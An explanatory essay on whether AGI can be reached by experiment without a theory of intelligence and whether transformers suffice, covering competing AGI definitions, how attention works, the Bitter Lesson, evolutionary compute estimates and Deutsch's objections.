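# Can AGI be found by experiment without a theory of intelligence, and can transformers reach it?

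## What is meant by AGI, a theory of intelligence and a transformer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most AI programs have a far narrower purpose, such as playing chess or filtering spam. The ambition to build something broader is as old as AI research, but the name spread only after 2006, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published an edited book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. Wang (2007) writes, in an online introduction with the same title, that many AGI researchers regard AGI as simply the original goal of AI, with a "G" added to distinguish it from work on single problems.

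Two disputes now shape forecasts of when AGI will come. The first is over whether engineers can reach it by building systems, measuring them and keeping what works, or whether they first need a theory of how intelligence works. The second is over whether the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals, can reach AGI or must be replaced. A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on data.

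### Three definitions of AGI

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Within hours the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to the consultancy Forrester in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The complaint about definitions is reasonable, because the definitions in use measure different things.

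OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also uses an economic definition, under which a system is AGI if it can do most of the paid work in many different fields at least as well as people do. In practice, the tests cover work done on a computer.

A psychometric definition of AGI starts from the tests that psychologists give to people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, equally weighted, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of statistical work on test results. A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5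 got full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure "human-level" AI, not "economy-level" AI.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, rather than how well it performs. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that knew everything in every textbook would not meet this definition if it needed a million rounds to learn a new card game.

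GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how much the choice of definition matters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing with the words quoted in Axios's headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

By the economic definition, the evidence suggests that AGI has not yet arrived. TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. The research institute Epoch AI tested leading models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In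 a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including Astra's successor, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Work at one small institute is a limited sample of the economy, and a system could do most paid work without meeting Epoch's standard. Broader tests cover more kinds of work, but their tasks are tidier than real jobs, and Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

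The psychometric scores date from October 2025, before Astra existed. But a system with no long-term memory storage cannot score above 90%, however good it is at the other nine abilities. Forrester writes that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". If that is right, Astra is not AGI by this definition.

Astra comes closest to AGI under the learning-based definition. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize still declines to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, whereas the definition covers any skill. The action count also starts when the game does, so it leaves out Astra's training.

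Others use their own definitions. Forrester says AGI is here but "barely competent", based on criteria it wrote down in 2025. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested one claim that AGI had arrived against five families of definition, and only the family based on task performance supported it. The paper's evidence is from 2024 and 2025 and a single author did all the scoring, but the result for Astra is much the same.

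Forecasts also depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But better definitions would not end the argument. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training who use the same data and the same definition still reach very different conclusions.

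### What "a theory" can mean

People who think AGI needs a theory of intelligence usually mean an explanation of what intelligence is and what mechanisms produce it, detailed enough to guide the design of an intelligent system. Wang describes a typical AGI project as starting with a theory in ordinary language, then turning it into a mathematical or symbolic model, and then into a program. However, the existing work called "theory" is of several different kinds.

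One kind of theory of intelligence is a formal definition of ideal intelligence. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a perfect agent. The agent considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. AIXI is uncomputable, which means no computer can run it.

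Psychologists instead mean an account of the mechanisms of human thought. ACT-R, a long-running model of the mind, represents thinking as the firing of if-then rules, with equations that govern which rule fires and how quickly a memory is recalled. Researchers test the model by running it on a task, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and comparing its results with people's.

A predictive science of trained networks would be different again. It would let an engineer predict, before training, what a network of a given design, size and training data could do. Only fragments of this science exist. The most famous are the scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. Researchers found these regularities by measurement and did not derive them from a deeper theory.

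Having one of these theories does not give you the others. AIXI specifies what a perfect agent would do, but it doesn't provide a design that a real computer could run or explain how people manage with limited time. A finished ACT-R would explain human thought, but not whether a machine that works quite differently could match it. A good science of neural networks might predict a model's exam results precisely without explaining what intelligence is. "We have no theory" can therefore be true of one kind of theory and false of another, so anyone who argues that AGI needs a theory has to say which kind they mean.

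### How a transformer works

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 as a design for machine translation. A language model built on it has one basic operation, which is to estimate what comes next in a given text.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often of 100,000 or more. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In a large model, each vector has thousands of numbers. The model also encodes each token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.

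At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about money. Attention is the step in which each position draws information from other positions. The model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three further vectors: a query (roughly, what this position is looking for), a key (what it has to offer) and a value (the information it passes on). With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

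softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the number of entries in each key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key: multiply the matching entries, add up the results, and the total is large when the two vectors point the same way. Division by √d keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the row's total.

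In an example with the three tokens "The cat slept" and d = 4, the query for "slept" is (1, 1, 0, 2). The values have only two entries here, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |
| slept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

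The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their total, 11.11. The output for "slept" is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (0, 4) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (0.58, 3.15). Most of it comes from "cat", so the vector for "slept" now contains information about who slept. In a language model, each token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so "cat" gets nothing from "slept". A large model runs many of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds the combined result to the vector it started from.

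After attention has moved information between positions, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a simple function (setting negative numbers to zero, for instance) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Large models stack dozens of pairs of attention and feed-forward layers.

The model uses the last vector at the top of the stack to compute a score for every token on its list, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After "The cat slept", the token "on" might get a probability of 0.25. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. Critics of the design often point out that the stack has a fixed number of layers, so each pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, and that the weights ordinarily don't change after training.

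### From a network to a working system

An untrained transformer produces gibberish. Pretraining gives it useful weights by running it over trillions of tokens of text and comparing its predictions with the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The computer uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, adjusts all the weights at once, and repeats the process.

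Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings and examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has become a large part of this stage. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a proof or code with tests, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. Training then makes the token sequences that led to verified answers more probable and the others less probable.

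Such training encourages chain of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and reads back as it works towards an answer. A model asked for 47 × 36 can write 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 1,692. Each token it writes adds another pass through the stack, and the text stores the partial results. In tool use, the model also writes commands in an agreed format. A surrounding program carries out each command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and pastes the result into the text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The harness also builds the prompts and tracks the state of the task.

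### The model alone or the system around it

"Can transformers reach AGI?" can therefore be read narrowly, as a question about the architecture alone, or broadly, as a question about a language model system, which includes the trained model, its written reasoning, tools, external memory and any other models it works with. Performance can differ widely between the two. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

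Many arguments about transformers arise because one side is talking about the transformer and the other about the system built around it. A critic may point out that a transformer with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a conversation, and a defender may answer that the system can save notes to a file and read them the next day. Both can be right, and they disagree only if the critic also thinks that notes are a poor substitute for learning, which is a claim about the system.

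The definition of a transformer is not sharp either. The newsletter Latent.Space, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes Astra as "lightly looped", which suggests that data pass through some layers more than once. Hybrid designs mix attention with other kinds of layer. Whether to count these as transformers is partly a matter of convention, and a broader definition makes it easier to claim that transformers can reach AGI.

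### Two separate disputes

The dispute over method is about how people search for AGI, and the dispute over the transformer is about what kind of system they will find. Settling one doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible positions.

Brockman's belief that OpenAI has already reached AGI implies that experiment was enough and that something at least close to a transformer was enough. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model, without listing a theory of intelligence among them. Wang, who designed NARS, a reasoning system built from stated principles, takes nearly the opposite position on both points and insists that AGI is not synonymous with language models. Mixed positions are just as coherent. An engineer may think the transformer is a dead end and still expect laboratories to find its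 successor by trying one design after another. A theorist may accept that some setting of a transformer's weights would amount to AGI but doubt that anyone will find the training that produces it without first understanding what intelligence requires.

Evidence on one dispute can still bear on the other. If a system built on transformers reaches AGI through today's trial and error, a prior theory was not necessary, and theorists who trust transformers but not trial and error are wrong. If transformers stall, the dispute over method matters more, because researchers will then have to find a replacement.

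## The case that AGI can be found by experiment

People who expect to reach AGI by experiment often point out that natural selection produced human beings without a theory of intelligence. They argue that engineers should also be able to produce intelligence without one, since engineers can plan ahead and evolution can't.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950) compared AI research with evolution in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He first estimated the work needed to program an adult mind directly. He thought 10⁹ binary digits of storage would probably be enough, and he could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could finish in fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹) if none of their work was discarded.

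Turing suggested a quicker way, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. Nobody would get the program right the first time, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

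He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter can measure an advantage sooner than survival reveals it. An experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can also think of a change that might fix it, whereas evolution depends on random mutations.

Turing wrote that an experimenter teaching a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He also argued that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments can't receive more information than the number of them, so he wanted a second channel, such as language. Developers of language models have arrived at a similar combination, in which text supplies most of what a model learns and rewards refine it.

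Turing had little evidence for any of this. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views.

### Evolution as an existence proof

Hans Moravec, who built an early self-driving robot at Stanford, thought AI was "very like evolution" (Moravec, 1980). In an appendix to his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover*, he described colleagues who likened AI to mathematics, theoretical physics, biology, introspective psychology or engineering. He preferred to ask of any program "how well does it work?", whether or not it fitted the current theory of intelligence.

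His evidence that such a search could succeed came from animals. Birds and octopuses evolved large brains separately from mammals, and the last ancestor that people share with octopuses was a precursor to worms that had only a few neurons. Yet an octopus shown a lobster in a corked bowl probed the glass for a while, then wrapped some arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. If intelligence evolved more than once from such simple beginnings, it seems less likely to have been a fluke.

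The philosopher David Chalmers condensed the argument in 2010 into a form that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote and examine. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. So they probably can. The middle step covers several assumptions, and a fuller version of the case for experiment would be:

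1. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory of it.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck. Designs for general intelligence are therefore common enough, and close enough to simpler designs, for a search to find them.
3. Researchers can search better than natural selection, because they choose what to test, diagnose failures and reuse each other's discoveries.
4. Enough computing power for the search is available, or soon will be.
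5. Researchers can tell when one design is closer to general intelligence than another, so the search has something to follow.
6. Researchers can therefore reach AGI by trying designs and keeping what works, without first having a theory of intelligence.

The conclusion leaves room for theory to be useful and includes no date for AGI. Few scientists would dispute that evolution produced intelligence without a theory. Each of the other assumptions has critics, including David Deutsch and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think that understanding has to come first.

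### What the history of AI adds

Evolution provides no evidence that researchers search better than nature does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such optimism needs other evidence, and the obvious place to look is the record of AI research.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known reading of that record. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. He gives four cases:

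- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to use human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and search combined with learning from self-play made that effort irrelevant.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did far more computation, and neural networks later went further in the same direction.
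- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or other features that people had designed. Neural networks learned their own features and did much better.

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but a typical research project is too short to benefit. Within the project, building in knowledge is the best way to improve a result. Over a longer period, that knowledge holds the system back because it complicates the program and makes the extra computing power harder to use. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries, above all search and learning, and not what people have already discovered.

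This is good evidence against programming a theory of how people think into a machine. It is weaker evidence against using a mathematical theory of learning. The winning speech systems used hidden Markov models, which came from statistics. The winning vision systems used convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

Sutton's four cases also have clear scores, such as whether a program wins a game or transcribes a word correctly, so researchers could always see which method was ahead. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks where the class of such problems ends. He accepts that scaling has kept outperforming other methods, but asks what to do about problems outside that class if today's transformers run into diminishing returns there.

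An older objection is that computing power is useless without the right ideas. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) was probably written by John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, and survives in a Stanford archive under his initials. The author saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that existing computers could do it if somebody programmed them well enough. The leading systems now use far more than a billion times the power of a 1976 computer, but they also use ideas that AI researchers did not have then. The objection was right that power alone would not be enough. That doesn't mean the missing ideas had to come from a theory of intelligence. The transformer, for example, came out of work on machine translation.

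Jeff Clune extended Sutton's lesson by proposing to automate the design of AI itself. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual approach the manual path. Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, such as memory, attention and planning, and then combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine, a stage Clune compares to the Apollo programme. His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would learn its own architecture, learning rule and training environments. Automatic searches had already found better architectures than people had for two standard image-recognition tests. Clune called AI-generating algorithms the only approach certain to work, since evolution is an example of one. He thought they were more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, though with high uncertainty.

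Clune's paper also gives reasons to doubt that AGI can be found simply by keeping whatever scores best. Scientists and philosophers have failed for centuries to agree on what intelligence is and how to measure it, and even a perfect measure might not help. Clune takes an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so there would be no basis for choosing among them. Selecting for a score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for ever faster ways to heat food would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar.

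His remedy is a broader search, with a constantly growing range of environments, which still requires no theory of intelligence. But a laboratory that tunes one design to a handful of benchmarks is running a much narrower search than evolution did, though it might cite evolution as a precedent.

AI development since 2019 fits neither of Clune's paths neatly. People still design architectures by hand, as on the manual path. But they do not have to build each ability separately, because one general training procedure produces a single model that can translate, program and do a good deal of planning.

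### How lucky evolution was

The assumption that evolution did not need extraordinary luck is harder to defend than it looks. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under either hypothesis, everyone who can ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because observers exist only where it did. This is called an observation selection effect. The observation has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so by the ordinary rules of evidence it can't favour one over the other.

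Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is correct. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You know this, and you find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that exists, so your existence is no evidence about how the coin landed. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that there are many observers, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Applying the second assumption to evolution multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which removes the objection. But anyone who accepts this assumption and gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like them must become certain that it does.

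Some evidence remains under the self-sampling assumption too. The selection effect guarantees only that each step needed for human intelligence happened once, among our own ancestors. Octopuses, whose line separated from ours at least 560 million years ago, and crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also have good memories and use tools. One crow, called Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Complex learning therefore evolved more than once, at least among animals that already had simple nervous systems.

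This evidence has gaps. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor of octopuses and people may have had some lucky feature that nobody has noticed. A crow's brain may work in a way that could never scale up to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can't be scaled up to do science. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although the first species to reach it may have prevented others from doing so.

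The timing of evolution gives a further clue. Call a step hard if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which will probably remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets like Earth where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it appears this early is therefore about

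(4.5/5.6)ⁿ

which is 0.8 for one hard step, about 0.2 for seven and about 0.01 for twenty. Dozens of hard steps are unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees. The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step could still have been astronomically improbable.

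How much this selection effect matters for AI depends on which steps in evolution were improbable. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore them, because they already have computers. The case for experiment is seriously weakened only if the evolution of brains was the improbable part. Octopuses and crows, which evolved their intelligence separately from ours, are evidence against that for much of the path to human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it.

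AI research provides evidence without this selection effect. If neural networks had failed to learn language, people would still be here to record the failure. The networks' successes are therefore better evidence about how hard the search is than the existence of humans is, but only for the abilities the networks have acquired.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish the general claim that intelligence is not too hard to find from the more specific claim that engineers could find it by running an evolutionary search on a computer. We can estimate how much computation such a search would need.

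Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate in 2020, in a forecast based on what she called biological anchors. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as a proof of concept and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Her evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, most of them tiny worms, and that each nervous system did the equivalent of 10⁴ arithmetical operations per second. That gives 10²⁵ operations per second, or 10⁴¹ operations over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

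Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, so the other side of the comparison needs an assumption. Take 10²⁷ operations as a round figure for the largest training run of 2026, and suppose that the largest run grows fourfold each year, which is about the pace of the past decade. The years needed to reach 10⁴¹ are then

log(10⁴¹/10²⁷) / log 4 = 14/0.602 ≈ 23

which points to about 2049. Being wrong by a factor of ten about today's largest run would shift the answer by less than two years.

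The estimate of evolution's computation is very uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviewed criticisms of Cotra's figure and offered 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ as a possible replacement. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals, and estimated that about 10²⁵ are alive at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution with a very simple model, which needs 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. More realistic neuron models would raise that total by many orders of magnitude.

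| Target | Growth in computing power | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | Fourfold a year | 23 |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | Fivefold a year | 20 |
| 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Fourfold a year | 22 |
| 3 × 10⁴⁴ (Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons) | Fourfold a year | 29 |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra) | Tenfold every 6.7 years | 94 |

The growth rate matters much more than the target. Fourfold annual growth depends on rising budgets as well as better chips, and it makes the largest run about a thousand times larger every five years. No company can raise its budget fast enough to sustain that for two decades. The last row shows the result if budgets stay flat and computers improve only at the pace that Shulman and Bostrom reported in 2012. Even that pace is fast by biological standards. Moravec (1998) estimated that computers' capacity was growing about ten million times faster than nervous systems'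 capacity had grown.

These dates are not forecasts of AGI. The evolution anchor is closer to an upper bound on the computation needed, because evolution was a wasteful way to find intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Selection often worked against larger brains, because they use energy and take time to mature. An engineer could avoid all of this, though Shulman and Bostrom say that no one knows whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that training a transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take more computation than evolution did.

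The figure of 10⁴¹ is not a strict bound, however. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, a faithful rerun would usually fail to produce it, and researchers might have to simulate many planets. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the complete physical world in which animals evolved. A simpler environment might be good enough, or even better, but nobody has shown that it would be.

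Another of Cotra's anchors suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right learning algorithm. A human brain may do the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 10²⁴ over the roughly 30 years it takes to grow up. A training run of 10²⁷ operations is already a thousand times larger. If these estimates are roughly right, someone who had the learning algorithm of a child's brain would have enough computing power to train it today. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the one for a single childhood because it includes the search for that algorithm.

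### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead expects people to write the algorithm themselves. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he rejects a scenario in which an automatic search does the real design work, produces a learning algorithm that its programmers don't understand, and then plays no further part while the new algorithm goes on learning by itself.

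Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with source code, and evolution with the engineers who write it. Learning during a person's lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained model.

Byrnes's first reason is that automatic search is good at producing programs that are very complicated but need little compute to run. An image classifier is an ideal case, because it has to capture what trucks look like from every angle, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, works by fairly simple principles, but testing it can take weeks on a supercomputer. If each test of a would-be AGI took months, an automatic search would have too few trials to design anything from scratch. Programmers would instead look at each result, form a hypothesis and change the code. Byrnes adds that an algorithm nobody understands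 would run more slowly, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because neither programmers nor their tools could adapt it to the hardware.

If Byrnes is right, Clune's proposal is much less appealing and the 10⁴¹ operations are largely irrelevant, but most of the case for experiment still holds. What Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach includes trial and error and hypothesis testing, as well as attempts to understand the brain and the nature of intelligence. Turing's child machine fits this description well, since its experimenter writes the learning program, watches it learn and rewrites it.

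Finding AGI by experiment would still require some understanding. According to Byrnes, people will understand how the learning algorithm works, though not everything it has learned. That is less than a theory of intelligence, and engineers can gain this kind of understanding from the experiments themselves.

Byrnes identified the weakest point in his own argument. Training, which is an automatic search, gave language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) the ability to learn some new things from a prompt while their weights stay fixed. He doubted that this ability could extend a model's knowledge indefinitely. If it could, AGI might emerge from training after all, and the comparison with evolution would be a good one.

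### Steam engines, vaccines and aeroplanes

Practice has often come before theory in other technologies. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine by 1712. John Smeaton later improved the design greatly through systematic tests, and James Watt added a separate condenser after measuring how much steam the old engine wasted. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. The early builders did have some science to draw on, since Newcomen's engine used atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the 1600s. But they built an industry without a theory of how heat becomes work.

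Vaccination is a more qualified success. In 1796, Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox protects people against smallpox. He knew nothing of viruses or the immune system, but he tested a piece of country lore that milkmaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. His method depended on a lucky fact about two related diseases, and it didn't show anyone how to make a vaccine against a third. Louis Pasteur's laboratory produced the next vaccines more than 80 years later, with the help of the new germ theory. So experiment can find one solution and then stall. That may be less of a drawback for AGI, since a single success would show that experiment can find it.

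Flight is the precedent that both sides claim. Moravec observed that birds, bats and insects had shown it to be possible long before people managed it. Byrnes notes that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but did not breed aeroplanes. The brothers were not simply tinkering, either. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced much less lift than the published data predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wings. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

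L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. The accepted value of k was about 0.005 in the units of the day. The Wrights' measurements implied about 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by half. With corrected figures they could design a wing on paper and know roughly what it would lift.

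When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the modern explanation of why a wing produces lift was only beginning to take shape, and it contributed nothing to their aeroplane. They relied on a formula that worked and constants they had measured themselves. Scaling laws also give the builders of language models formulas with measured constants, although these predict error on text, not intelligence.

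These precedents are all successes, which people remember better than failures. Alchemists also experimented for centuries without an adequate theory, and they never turned lead into gold, because no chemical process can. The engine builders, Jenner and the Wrights had a problem they could solve with the means at hand and a clear test of progress: how much water an engine raised per bushel of coal, whether a patient caught smallpox, or how long an aircraft stayed in the air. Researchers looking for AGI have many tests but still disagree about which of them measure it.

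## The case that a theory of intelligence must come first

People who think AGI needs a theory may be making any of four claims. The conceptual claim is that nobody can program an ability, or recognise it in a machine, without understanding what it is. The practical claim is that a search without understanding would take too long or cost too much. The computational claim is that no feasible amount of computing is enough to learn human-like behaviour from data. The most sweeping claim is that nobody can ever have an adequate model of intelligence, so AGI is impossible by any route.

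These claims can conflict. The physicist David Deutsch defends the conceptual claim and is certain that AGI is possible. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think AGI is impossible and reject a principle that bears Deutsch's name.

### Deutsch on creating explanations

Deutsch made his case in "Creative Blocks", an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that the laws of physics require a physical object, including a brain, to do. Yet he thought that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been.

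David Deutsch blamed the lack of AGI on a mistaken idea of what brains do. He argued that people are set apart by their ability to create new explanations, for example that apples fall because space-time is curved. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people do this by guessing and then looking for errors in their guesses, and that observations can't supply the guesses. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes one of his examples. He had seen thousands of dates in years beginning with 19, but he wasn't surprised when the years began with 20. A machine that only extended past patterns would have predicted that years would keep beginning with 19.

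Deutsch also argues that programmers can't test for general intelligence by checking a program's output against a specification. They can specify what a temperature converter should output, but not what a program should output to explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. If they list the acceptable explanations in advance, they have already done the creative work, and nothing on the list will be new. If they can't write the list, they have nothing to compare the output with. Deutsch concludes that the program must have the right inner workings, and that programmers must know what those are. He rejects evolutionary algorithms for a similar reason, since judging the candidates would require the same ability the algorithm is meant to produce.

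But people can often test an answer that they could not have listed in advance. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a program could generate hypotheses about dark matter, work out their consequences and compare them with existing data. Mathematicians check proofs they could never have found, and AI systems trained on checkable tasks have proved theorems that were open problems. People can judge answers that can't be checked automatically, as in Turing's plan for a child machine. Natural selection produced creatures that can explain things, although no judge that understood explanation guided the process.

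Another participant defended Deutsch by arguing that a search can't test every possible explanation, just as a Go program can't consider every sequence of moves, so it needs some sense of which guesses are promising. That is true, but the problem is then one of efficiency, and Go programs solved theirs by learning which moves look promising.

Deutsch's calendar example shows less than he wants it to. A learner that has seen only the years 1990 to 1999 has no reason to expect 2000, even if it records the date every second instead of every day, but seeing how people count would give it one. The theory of induction behind AIXI, for instance, considers hypotheses in which the first two digits eventually change.

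Deutsch also argued that the missing idea may be small. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he reasoned that the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and that perhaps "just a single idea" separates researchers from success. The inference is weak because chimpanzees may already have most of what general intelligence requires. The genetic difference would then supply only the last part, and a programmer would need the other parts too.

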